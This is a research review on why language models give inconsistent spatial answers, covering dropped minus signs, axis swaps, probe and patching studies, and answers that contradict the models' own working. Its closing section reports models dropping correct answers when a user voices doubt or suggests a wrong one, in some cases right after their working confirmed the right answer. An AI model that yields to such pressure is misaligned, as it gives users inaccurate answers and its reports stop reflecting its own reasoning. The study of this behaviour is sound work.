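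Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, applied this score to maps. The model had to answer northeast, northwest, southeast or southwest, and the east-west and north-south parts were scored separately. They asked about every pair of places in both orders, so 20 places gave 190 pairs and 380 questions. A model that always answered "northeast" would contradict itself on all 190 pairs, and half of its answers would have to change. The score is the smallest number of answers that must be reversed, divided by the number of pairs, so this model would score 100%. A score of 20% means that about one answer in ten has to change. Finding the smallest number of reversals takes too long for large sets, so they used an approximation that can overstate that number.

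### One map described in three ways

Lin and colleagues gave twelve models a fictional map of 20 points, with whole-number coordinates between −10 and 9. One prompt listed the coordinates, another gave each point's offset from a central point, and a third gave a chain of offsets, each leading from one point to the next.

The three prompts describe the same map but require different amounts of work. With coordinates, or with offsets from one centre, the model only has to compare two numbers on each axis. With a chain, it has to add up all the offsets between the two points. In a chain of 20 points, there are seven of these offsets on average and 19 at most. A sign error in any one of them can reverse the answer.

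The table gives the scores as percentages, first for east-west and then for north-south. Lower is better.

| Model | Coordinates | Offsets from one centre | Chain of offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 | 4.7 / 3.7 | 72.7 / 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 26.7 / 26.2 |
| o1-mini | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0 | 6.3 / 6.3 |
| o4-mini | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3.15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.5 / 30.1 | 61.7 / 44.0 | 76.2 / 76.9 |

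Lin and colleagues call these inconsistency scores, but when the prompt supplies the map, they define the score as an error rate, the share of answers that disagree with the true positions. The zeros therefore mean that the model's answers were all correct, not just consistent with one another.

As an error rate, GPT-4o's 72% is odd, because guessing would get each axis wrong only half the time. The more likely explanation seems to be that Lin and colleagues divided by the number of pairs here too, which would double the error rate. In that case, GPT-4o got about 36% of the answers wrong and DeepSeek-R1 about 13%. Another possibility is that GPT-4o read many offsets backwards, since "Object 1 to Object 0 is east" could mean that either object is the eastern one. But answers based on backward offsets would still mostly agree with one another, on a mirror-image map, and GPT-4o scored about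 as badly (76% and 74%) under a second method that fits a map to the answers without using the true positions. With either explanation, chains were much harder for both models, while o4-mini made almost no mistakes.

Lin and colleagues also gave the models chains of offsets that contradicted each other and allowed them to answer that the facts were inconsistent. GPT-4o gave that answer in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. The researchers give no matching figure for consistent facts, so these results don't show how often the models would wrongly call them inconsistent.

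### Negative longitudes

Lin and colleagues also asked about real places, 20 US cities and 51 states (presumably counting Washington, D.C.), without giving the models any positions. Here the score does measure contradiction. Llama-3-8B scored 82% on the cities' east-west positions and 26% on their north-south positions. Qwen2-7B scored 84% and 18%, and GPT-4o scored 0% on both.

Lin and colleagues trace the difference to minus signs. Longitudes in the United States are normally written as negative numbers and latitudes as positive ones. A place at −82° is east of a place at −91°, because −82 is the larger number, but a model that compares 82 with 91 gets the opposite answer.

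A model that ignored the minus sign every time would produce a mirror image of the country, with California on the right, and would score 0%. The high east-west scores must come from models that handled the sign differently from one question to the next. (Models also omit minus signs in plain subtraction, with no map involved.)

The same error appears when models write coordinates. Masis and O'Connor (2025), in *Coordinates from Context*, gave models descriptions such as "about midway between Winsford and Crewe" and asked for the latitudes and longitudes of a box around the place. Some models wrote 95.163 instead of −95.163, which moves a place from roughly the longitude of Houston to that of Myanmar. Qwen 14B flipped a sign in 15 of 100 randomly chosen answers, but in only 1 of 100 when the prompt included the coordinates of the places mentioned. Llama 405B flipped none in either case. Masis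 and O'Connor suggest, but didn't test, that models may not learn a consistent meaning for the minus sign because hemispheres are written both as signs and as letters ("45°S").

Stronger models can work with signed coordinates reliably. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested models on finding the compass bearing from one point to another, and GPT-5.1 scored 99.9%. GPT-4.1 scored 97.5%, but it sometimes swapped the axes when converting a position from decimals to degrees, minutes and seconds. In one case it got every digit right but labelled the latitude "E" and the longitude "N".

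GPT-5.1 scored only 70.7% when Truong and colleagues asked it to choose north, south, east or west instead of calculating a bearing. The apparent contradiction with its own calculations may be partly due to the marking. One published question asks for the direction from a town in Kenya to a place in Portugal, and the answer key gives west, presumably because the longitudes differ by slightly more than the latitudes. But the shortest route over the globe starts at a bearing of about 321°, which is closer to north, so a model that calculated the bearing correctly and answered "north" would be marked wrong.

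Researchers make these mistakes too. In a summary table, Truong and colleagues print the Kenya question with the two points swapped but the answer still given as "west". A worked example in one of Masis and O'Connor's prompts gave Paris a longitude of 48.859 and a latitude of 2.264, which is an axis swap.

### Reversing the order but not the relation

Lin and colleagues found that models sometimes made the same error that appears in that summary table. When asked for the position of A relative to B, a model might first compute the position of B relative to A, then swap the objects into the requested order without reversing the direction. For example, if B is northeast of A, the model would answer that A is northeast of B.

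Lin and colleagues don't count these cases, but *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) reports related error rates for models answering questions about images. After writing a true relation, the models got 29.5% of questions about its converse wrong, compared with 2.4% of questions that restated the relation.

In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) asked each question in two versions, exchanging either the two objects in the question or their positions in the scene. They counted a pair as correct only if the model answered both versions correctly. Two text-only Vicuna models got 50% of the individual questions right by nearly always answering "left" or "above", but got none of the pairs right. Five of the ten image-reading models got every individual question and every pair right on images of simple synthetic scenes.

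Models usually score lower on pairs of questions than on single questions, even when reversal adds no difficulty, because they must answer both questions correctly. On photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral got 89% of single questions right, 81% of pairs when the objects swapped roles in the question, and 78% when they swapped places. If its errors were independent, it would get about 79% of pairs right (0.89 × 0.89), so these results don't suggest that reversal itself caused the lower scores.

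### Mirrored viewpoints in real rooms

The newest models in these tests still give contradictory answers when the viewpoint changes. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues tested 23 image-reading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 994 questions about 72 scanned indoor scenes. In the main test, the model moves from one photograph to another for up to 40 steps and then answers several questions together. In a comparison test, it is given the photographs from an ideal route, which contain all the evidence it needs. Both tests supply the position and heading for each photograph.

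For directions, the model chooses among front-left, front-right, back-left and back-right. On the ideal route, 91% of GPT-6 Luna's errors and 83% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's were wrong on only one axis, such as answering front-left when the correct answer was front-right. If errors were random, 67% would be of this kind, because two of the three wrong answers are wrong on only one axis. The weakest models were close to that level, with their errors spread evenly over the three wrong answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the more capable models locate the object but misalign the frame of reference.

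In one case, a cutting board was behind and to the right of the starting position. GPT-6.1 Terra had turned to face almost the opposite direction, so the board appeared on the left of its latest photograph. Converting back to the starting view should have swapped front with back and left with right. Terra correctly answered "back" but copied "left" from the photograph.

Some questions come in mirrored pairs. Suppose a sofa stands between a lamp and a door, off to one side. If it is front-right for someone at the lamp facing the door, it is front-left for someone at the door facing the lamp. Other questions come in sets that ask for two distances in metres and then which is longer. The answers to a pair or set violate a constraint when they can't all be true.

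When the proprietary models explored on their own, they violated 10 to 37% of the constraints between mirrored questions but at most 2.9% of those between distances. Chance accounts for little of this gap, since random answers would violate 75% of the mirrored constraints and about half of the distance ones. A comparison of distances is easy to keep consistent because the model can compare the two numbers in its own reply. It could have checked its mirrored answers in the same reply too, but it would have had to work out the change of viewpoint.

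Much of the disagreement disappeared when the models had all the evidence:

| Model | Mirrored constraints violated, own exploration | Mirrored constraints violated, ideal route |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 23.5% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.4% | 1.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.6% | 18.9% |

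There were only 53 mirrored constraints, so Opus's 3.8% is two violations and Sol's 1.9% is one. Terra appears to do well while exploring partly because it declined to answer many questions, and the rate covers only pairs in which a model answered both.

The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B violated 91% of the constraints while exploring, which is worse than chance. It may have often given the same answer to both questions, which always violates the constraint.

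### Wrong maps that agree, and contradictions from a good map

Two correct answers can't contradict each other, so every contradiction means the model made at least one error. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answers are correct. A model that reverses "left" everywhere produces a mirror-image room with no contradictions. Answers such as "northeast" also fix only the order of the objects along each axis, so a map with badly wrong distances can pass the test.

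A model can know the positions of places and still give contradictory answers about them. When Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the coordinates of US states, its accuracy on those facts rose from 27% to 96%, but its inconsistency score on questions comparing the states stayed at about 33%.

A model with a coherent map can still give contradictory answers if it makes occasional errors. Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained small models on sequences of turns from taxi rides in Manhattan. The best one made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes contained physically impossible streets. They then added random errors to true routes and concluded that occasional errors by a model with a good map couldn't explain the impossible streets.

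In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activations of the same model and found an accurate map of the intersections and the streets between them. On the test rides, they could read the taxi's intersection from the activations with 99% accuracy, although the model made an illegal move on 8.5% of the rides. The representations of different intersections overlap. On long rides far from the destination, the signal for the true position weakened, and the model sometimes chose a turn that was legal at another intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the model made fewer illegal moves.

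This model was trained only to predict turns, so a language model that contradicts itself about a room may do so for different reasons. The language model's answers alone can't show whether its internal map of the room is wrong or whether it makes mistakes when using an accurate map.

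## Experiments on subtraction and on what the model represents

On a line where x increases to the right, someone who starts at x = 4 and moves 9 steps left ends at −5. A model that adds 9 instead of subtracting it gets 13, which is a spatial mistake. A model that correctly sets up 4 − 9 can still answer 5, because it either got the subtraction wrong or reached −5 and omitted the minus sign.

The size of the error helps tell these mistakes apart. The answer is off by twice the offset (18 units here) if the model added instead of subtracting, as with the chair, and by twice the size of the correct coordinate (10 units) if it lost the minus sign. A model can lose a minus sign only when the result is negative, so a test in screen pixels, where every position is positive, won't detect this mistake. But an answer of 5 could come from a wrong subtraction or from a correct one written without its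 minus sign, and researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened.

### Subtraction with no space in it

In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested whether models lose minus signs in plain arithmetic. They used eight pretrained models, which had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Half of the problems had positive results and half had negative ones, and each appeared in five prompt forms. The researchers used only numbers that each model reads as one token (a small unit of text), which meant numbers up to 999 for the Llama and OLMo models and single digits for the Gemma and Qwen models.

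OLMo-2-32B got over 99% of additions right but only about 56% of subtractions. Nearly all the drop came from problems with negative results. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B were almost perfect when the result was positive and scored below 5% when it was negative. The same thing happened when the researchers wrote the problems as −b + a, so the a − b layout wasn't the cause.

The table covers only the problems with negative results. "Size right" is the percentage of answers that are correct ignoring the minus sign. The last column is for the instruction-tuned version of each model, given no worked examples.

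| Model | Fully right, no examples | Size right, no examples | Fully right, five examples | Size right, five examples | Instruction-tuned, fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.2 | 49.1 | 1.5 | 90.7 | 99.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7 | 95.6 | 19.0 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
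| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7 | 96.6 | 5.1 | 94.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 36.9 | 4.9 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 90.7 | 100.0 |

Jobanputra and colleagues conclude that models often compute the right magnitude and omit the sign. When the prompt has no worked examples, this describes the two OLMo models well but not the Gemma models, Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B, which got the magnitude wrong most of the time. Always answering 1 would score 20%, because 9 of the 45 pairs of different digits are one apart, so Gemma-2-9B's 24.9% is barely better.

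The results with five examples support the conclusion better. Every model got the size of the answer right at least 87% of the time, but most still left out the minus sign. The two Gemma models never gave a correct negative answer. Only Qwen3-14B usually included the sign, and its score fell to 15% with ten examples.

The wording of the prompts may explain some of this. At least three of the five forms asked for "the difference", and in everyday English the difference between 3 and 8 is 5. But the problems written as −b + a are harder to read that way, and the models failed on those too.

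The instruction-tuned versions scored between 88% and 100%. Jobanputra and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning included subtractions with negative results, and they found such problems in OLMo-2's training data. But they let the tuned models write up to 500 tokens, compared with 20 for the pretrained ones, so some of the gain may come from having space to show their working.

People mostly use instruction-tuned models, and the ones tested here date from 2024 and 2025, so current products should rarely drop the minus sign in a single subtraction. The error could still matter on long routes with an older model. OLMo-2-32B gets 88% of these subtractions right, so if its errors were independent, it would get ten in a row right only about 29% of the time.

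### Reading the sign from inside the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every possible next token. To find out what information the activations contain, researchers record them for many prompts and train a probe to predict some quantity from them. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, and for a yes-or-no question it checks whether the sum is above a threshold.

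Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear probes on the last layer of three of the pretrained models to predict whether the result should be negative. The probes were right 100% of the time for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and 99.7% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers take this to mean that the models represent the sign internally but often omit it from their output.

The probes don't quite establish that the model works out the sign. The result of a − b is negative exactly when a is smaller than b, and a probe can make that comparison with a weighted sum. If the last layer still carries the two original numbers in a simple form, the probe can find the sign by subtracting one from the other, even if the model never did. A stronger test would change the activations in the direction that the probe reads and check whether a minus sign appears in the answer.

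A model may not use a result it has computed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, notes that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later parts of the model don't use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) similarly notes that activations contain more information than the next-token predictions do, so some of it may be lost in the last step, when the model converts activations into scores.

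Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that a probe alone can point to the wrong layers as the source of a model's answer. They tested a small image model trained to count shapes, using activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another and checking whether the answer changes. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches that contained shapes, but copying those patches' activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate on those patches, yet copying a single patch's activations from a picture of two shapes into a picture of one shape changed the answer from 1 to 2.

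Language models show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. When they removed components that the probe relied on but that the model's answer was not especially sensitive to, only 6% of the model's true-or-false answers changed. When they removed components that mattered to both the probe and the answer, between 13% and 27% changed, depending on how many components they removed. Removing random components changed 1%.

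*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a network built for puzzles, not a language model, and found that probes could read many facts about a maze from the network's activations. Removing the directions that the probes used either had little effect on the network's performance or had about the same effect as removing random directions.

### How models add and subtract

Researchers have used patching to work out how models do arithmetic, mostly with small models that are now old, and their accounts differ. Nikankin and colleagues describe a "bag of heuristics", in which separate neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers. Lindsey and colleagues describe two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit.

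Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of numbers up to 99. They found that these models represent a number a approximately as

C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a matrix that converts the list into activations. The first entry is a straight line that grows with the number. Each pair of cosine and sine is a hand on a dial that makes a full turn every T units. To add 7 and 5, the model in effect turns the hands: the dial of ten goes past the top and stops at 2, and the dial of a hundred stops at 12. Together they identify the answer.

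For subtraction, Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only a − 23 with a of at least 23, so the result was never negative. The dials don't explain lost minus signs. For 4 − 7, the dial of ten stops at 7 and the dial of a hundred at 97, so a model that answers 3 instead of −3 must be getting the size in some other way, perhaps by subtracting the smaller number from the larger.

Language models seem to use separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) identified these groups in models such as Llama-3-8B. When they gave the model 347 + 231, which equals 578, and copied in the activations of the units neurons from a run on 261 + 512, which equals 773, the model answered 573. Swaps like this changed only the intended digit in 7.5% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the model, the operation and the digit.

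Addition and subtraction used mostly different neurons. Among the 100 most important neurons for each digit in each layer of Llama-3-8B, the two operations shared between 9% and 20% on average. So there is little reason to expect a model that adds well to subtract well too. The main experiments again used only problems with positive answers, this time with three digits and no carrying or borrowing.

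The answer to an addition problem tends to form in the later layers. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) converted the activations of GPT-NeoX-20B, a 2022 model, into words at every layer. Numbers became much more likely around layer 9 of 44, but for larger sums the correct answer emerged only around layers 35 to 40 and became much more likely in the last layer. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) found that from about layer 16, three-digit addition in Llama-3 depends almost entirely on the activations at the last token of the prompt.

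Coordinate tasks usually present arithmetic in words. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) located the units that 13 models used for problems written in plain numbers, then tested how much the same units affected answers to problems in other formats. The models tended to get a problem right when those units had a strong effect on the answer. A model might therefore compute 4 − 9 correctly but get "9 steps left of x = 4" wrong, because the wording doesn't engage the same units.

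### Position and heading in small models

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for representations of position and heading in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written working. The three tasks, each given in English, Chinese and Arabic, were combining relations such as "B is left of A", tracking a heading through a series of turns, and following movement commands to a final coordinate.

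In English, the instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 49% on relations, 28% on headings and 62% on movement commands. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model had almost no ability to track a heading without writing anything down. This fits the difficulty with turns in the Grid Spatial Understanding tests.

Llama scored between 0 and 4% on all three tasks, far below guessing, probably because of the answer format. The researchers counted only the first token, so a model that began its answers with anything other than a letter would fail every question. Probes recovered about as much position information from Llama as from Qwen, which also suggests that Llama's spatial ability was not nearly as bad as its scores.

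On questions about relations, the models often got one axis right and the other wrong. In one of the published questions, B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C, and E is right of D. The steps left and right cancel out, so E is directly behind A. A model that leaves out one sideways step would choose "left and behind" or "right and behind", and both are among the options.

An and colleagues report that many failures on movement commands were purely arithmetic, which would mean that the model understood the commands but got the sums wrong. They don't say how many. The model's answer is a single letter, which doesn't show how the model reached it, so the cause has to be inferred from which wrong option the model chose.

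Some of the commands are also ambiguous. In one question, the position starts at (0, 0, 0), moves forward 3 and right 2, is reflected "across the z-axis", and moves up 1. The intended answer seems to be (2, 3, 1), which comes from reversing the sign of z while it is still zero. In ordinary geometry, a reflection across the z-axis reverses the signs of x and y instead and gives (−2, −3, 1), which isn't one of the options.

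#### What the probes found

An and colleagues scored their probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For relations in English, the best value for the tuned Qwen model was 0.37, at layer 19. For the final position after movement commands, the paper's text gives about 0.25 at layer 16, but its table gives 0.40 at layer 20. Even at 0.40, the typical error is about 77% of the error from always guessing the average, so the probe recovers position only partly. The table also lists layer 31 as the best layer of the untuned Qwen model, although that model has only 28 layers.

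For heading, the best values were around zero. A linear probe can fail even when the information is present, because the model might store it in a form that a weighted sum can't read. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, linear probes reconstructed a map of a grid with only 39.1% accuracy, and a more flexible kind of probe did better. But Qwen was also close to guessing on the heading questions, so it may not have tracked the heading.

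In a test like this, position is also easier for a probe to recover than heading. The final position is a weighted sum of the moves, so a probe can partly calculate it from activations that only record the moves. It can't do that for heading, because four right turns leave the traveller facing the original direction. The gap between position and heading may therefore partly reflect what the probe can calculate, as with the sign of a subtraction.

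Position was most readable in the middle layers and faded towards the output. An and colleagues interpret this as a loss of spatial information before the model makes its decision. Another explanation is that the model had to produce a letter from A to D, so by the last layers it may have already converted the position into a choice and no longer needed the coordinates.

They also have causal evidence. They changed one command, for example from "move left" to "move right", and copied activations from the changed run into the original run. The answers shifted towards those for the altered route, most strongly when the activations came from layers 14 to 18. This shows that the middle layers carry information the answer depends on, though that information could include the words "left" and "right" as well as a position.

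A second experiment is harder to interpret. Removing the features that responded most to spatial information reduced accuracy on heading questions by 29%. The model had scored only 28%, so this must be a relative drop, to about 20%, which is below chance. Removing the features may have disrupted how the model chose an answer letter.

Some models have an accurate map that a linear probe can read. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025), a probe of a model trained on a grid foraging task predicted coordinates with an R² of about 0.93, while other models in the study had no such clear map. What a model learns about space can depend heavily on its training.

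### Left and right in models that read images

Models that read images allow a more direct test, because researchers can change the position recorded for part of an image without changing what it looks like. The vision encoder, which processes the picture, divides it into small patches and gives each one a code for its row and column. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) reversed the column numbers without changing any pixels. In a picture W patches wide, with columns numbered from 0, the patch in column w got the code for column W − 1 − w.

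If the model takes left and right from this code, it should answer as if someone had flipped the picture, and it usually did. The table shows how often its answer matched the one it gave for a real flipped image, on 383 left-right questions.

| Model | Agreement with the answer to a flipped image, normal code | Agreement with the answer to a flipped image, reversed code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6% | 93.2% |
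| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 89.6% |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8% | 84.3% |

Among questions that each model answered correctly for both the normal and the flipped image, reversing the columns changed 88% to 95% of left-right answers but only 3% to 8% of up-down answers. Reversing the positions that the language part of the model assigns to the patches changed almost no left-right answers. This last test is weak for the Qwen2.5 model, because those positions barely affect its calculations, but changing the order of the patches also had little effect.

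Because there are only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes the answer will look like a reversal. Cui and colleagues therefore tried other rearrangements of the columns. Random rearrangements that swapped the order of the two objects changed the answer more often than random ones that kept it, by 19 to 31 percentage points, but even those that kept the order changed many answers. So the answers follow the order of the objects, but some of the effect comes from disruption alone.

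Shifting the code by half the width of the picture changed about 80% of answers. This is weaker evidence of disruption than it seems, because the shift also reverses the left-right order of any two objects on opposite sides of the middle.

A second set of questions offered left, right, on and under as options. Reversing the columns changed almost every left-right answer, and 72% to 95% of the answers switched to the opposite side. The rest mostly changed to "on" or "under", which again indicates some disruption.

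#### A reversed sign between the picture and the answer

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, found what looks like a sign error inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They asked the model where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, first with the picture and then with a blank grey image. On questions about front and back, it got 45% right with the blank image but only 31% with the picture, when guessing would give 50%. A probe could read the correct answer from the model's activations 77% of the time, so the model apparently had the information but used it the wrong way round.

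Liao and colleagues largely corrected the reversal in Qwen3-VL-8B by rotating the activations about half a turn, which raised the score on these questions from 21% to 77%. The same method worked only partly, or not at all, on other models.

The reversal may come from a convention rather than from faulty perception. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about front and behind correctly in another test, which used objects on a table. Liao and colleagues suggest that it had learned a different convention for the camera's viewpoint. But the ambiguity of "front" and "back" can't be the whole explanation, because asking instead which object was closer to the camera raised the score only from 28% to 33%.

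The questions about above and below show that a probe can be misleading. The probe reached 94%, its best result on any axis, but the model scored about 59% with the picture and 60% without it. Liao and colleagues attribute this to a habit of answering "above". A fixed habit wouldn't help a probe identify which answers should be "below", so the probe may have relied on the names of the objects. For example, a lamp is usually above a table.

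#### Errors that stay the same when the objects swap

The position code doesn't seem to cause most of the remaining mistakes. Cui and colleagues swapped the two objects in questions that three of the models had answered wrongly. This reverses the correct answer, but the models gave the same answer as before in 64% to 93% of cases. They may have had trouble locating the objects, or may have ignored the one they were supposed to measure from. Lin and colleagues also found errors in text where a model didn't reverse the relation when the question was reversed.

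These image models had at most 8 billion parameters. A text-only model has no vision encoder to supply a position code, so it must build any representation of left and right from the words that describe the layout.

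## Experiments on answers that contradict the written working

A model can get left and right the correct way round, calculate that the chair is at (6, 10), and then answer (6, 4). Answer contradictions like this have several possible causes:

- The model has memorised an answer, which competes with the one it calculated.
- The model copies the last answer stated in the text, even when the working reached a different result.
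- Something overrides the correct result as the model writes the answer, such as a wrong suggestion from the user.
- Training rewarded only the final answer, so the model never learned to keep its answer and its working in agreement.
- The output format requires the answer before the working.

These causes can overlap. For example, training might create the memorised answer that later competes with a calculation. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, so applying it to coordinates is an inference.

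### Memorised answers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an example from the model's training. The model was finding the area S of a triangle. It reached −½S = −12, which makes S 24, but it kept writing 48. Several times, it wrote that 48 was a mistake and then wrote 48 again. In its final response, it multiplied both sides by −2, got 24, and gave the area as 48 cm².

Anthropic calls this pattern "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems that had the wrong answer in the training data. In this case, the correct answer was 24, but training had rewarded the model for answering 48.

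To find out where the 48 came from, Anthropic used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. It traced the answer to a feature that promotes writing "48", and this feature was already active while the model processed the problem statement. A second tool, which puts activations into words, described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. So the wrong answer seems to have come from recognising the problem rather than from an algebra mistake. This analysis covers only one transcript.

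Anthropic did not see this behaviour in ordinary pilot use and did not expect it to occur often outside training. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered and gave the right answer, but sometimes it gave up and returned an empty list. It also thrashed over variable names in code, so faulty labels can't be the only cause. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour more broadly to memorised sequences.

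The 0.01% rate covers only thrashing, so it excludes other contradictions, such as when a model calculates 24 and then writes 48 once, without going back and forth between the two.

A model is unlikely to have memorised an answer for an invented layout like the one with the chair. Memorisation is more plausible for famous landmarks or published test questions in the training data. The variable names might also cause a contradiction. A model trained on many examples of "latitude, longitude" might write the numbers in that order even after its working correctly put longitude first, which would look like an axis swap.

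*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes two ways to change a question to test whether a model has memorised the answer. The first is a small edit that alters the meaning, which should change a calculated answer but may not change a memorised one. The second is a paraphrase, which should not affect a calculated answer but may disrupt recall.

Memorisation can also produce the opposite contradiction, a correct answer after wrong working. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that gave correct answers after researchers had corrupted their working. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers used GPT-5 to rewrite each problem with new numbers and names but the same solution steps, and repeated the test.

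*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) defines a "miracle step" as a jump from failed working to the correct answer. When models had to answer without any working, the correct answer was among their 64 most likely responses for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the dataset. Some of these matches could be chance, since 64 responses is a lot and many of the answers could be small whole numbers. Still, the result suggests that models often have some access to an answer that doesn't depend on the working.

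### Copying the last stated answer

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models school mathematics problems with worked solutions and asked for the answers. In the main test, every step was correct, but the last line stated a wrong answer.

Qwen2.5-3B got 97% of 500 problems right when it was given a worked solution whose closing line stated the correct answer. When the closing line stated a wrong answer, the model repeated it 63% of the time and gave the correct answer 28% of the time. The model got 6% right from the question alone, so it needed the worked solution.

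To test whether the model could extract an answer from the steps, Garcia removed the closing line on 200 problems, and the model still scored 58%. When Garcia added a more forceful wrong line, the model followed it 87% of the time. Since 58% and 87% add up to 145%, both results must hold for at least 45% of the problems. On those problems, the model could get the answer from the steps but gave the wrong one when the closing line stated it.

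Garcia also varied the steps and the closing line separately, with 300 problems for each combination. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly.

| | Correct closing line | Wrong closing line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

With a correct closing line, wrong steps cost the model only 5 points. With correct steps, a wrong closing line cost it 60.

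The position of the wrong answer in the prompt also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B repeated it in 59 of 100 problems when it came at the end of the worked solution, but in only 2 when it appeared in a "Context" line before the question.

Larger models followed the wrong line less often. The rate was 73% for Qwen3-8B, 48% for Qwen3-14B, 30% for Phi-4 (also 14B), and 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. All of these models are small by current standards, so the effect may be rare in the newest models, at least on school mathematics.

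#### Unexpected minus signs

Some of Garcia's results depend on whether the scoring counted minus signs. With the more forceful wrong line, Qwen2.5-7B's answer matched the wrong answer every time when signs were ignored, but only 30% of the time when they were counted. In the other 70% of cases, the model gave the same number with the opposite sign.

Garcia got a similar result by replacing the closing line with a filler sentence about verifying the computation. Qwen2.5-7B then reversed the sign of 94 answers out of 100, and Phi-3-mini reversed 58. A different filler sentence largely removed the problem for Phi-3-mini, which then scored 90%. The scorer could simply have read a dash as a minus sign. If the answer were a coordinate, this would look like a spatial sign error even though the model had the direction right.

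#### When copying causes a contradiction

The experiment shows how models respond to a wrong answer a researcher has planted, but it doesn't explain why a model would write one itself. Garcia partly addressed this by having Qwen2.5-3B write solutions to 300 problems and then planting wrong closing lines in them. The model followed those lines 69% of the time, so the effect doesn't depend on someone else having written the steps.

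A model that answers by copying the last position in its working contradicts that working only when the last position isn't the conclusion. For example, it might calculate that a chair is at (6, 10), add that the chair would be at (1, 9) if the person faced north, and then answer (1, 9). Copying is more likely to cause a contradiction when the working ends by exploring alternatives or checking itself.

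### Correct results that the answer does not use

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman studied contradictions that arise when a user disputes a model's answer. They asked models 700 questions from each of three tests, then challenged each answer eight times without offering new evidence. Some challenges expressed doubt or appealed to experts, and others suggested a specific wrong answer.

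One question was about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After the user wrote "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B worked through the options again and correctly concluded that the answer was C, but then answered D.

Li and colleagues looked at the first time each initially correct answer became wrong. On two multiple-choice tests, Qwen3-32B's working still reached the correct answer in about half of these cases with reasoning turned on, compared with 13 to 15% with it turned off. They conclude that reasoning creates the mismatch between the working and the answer.

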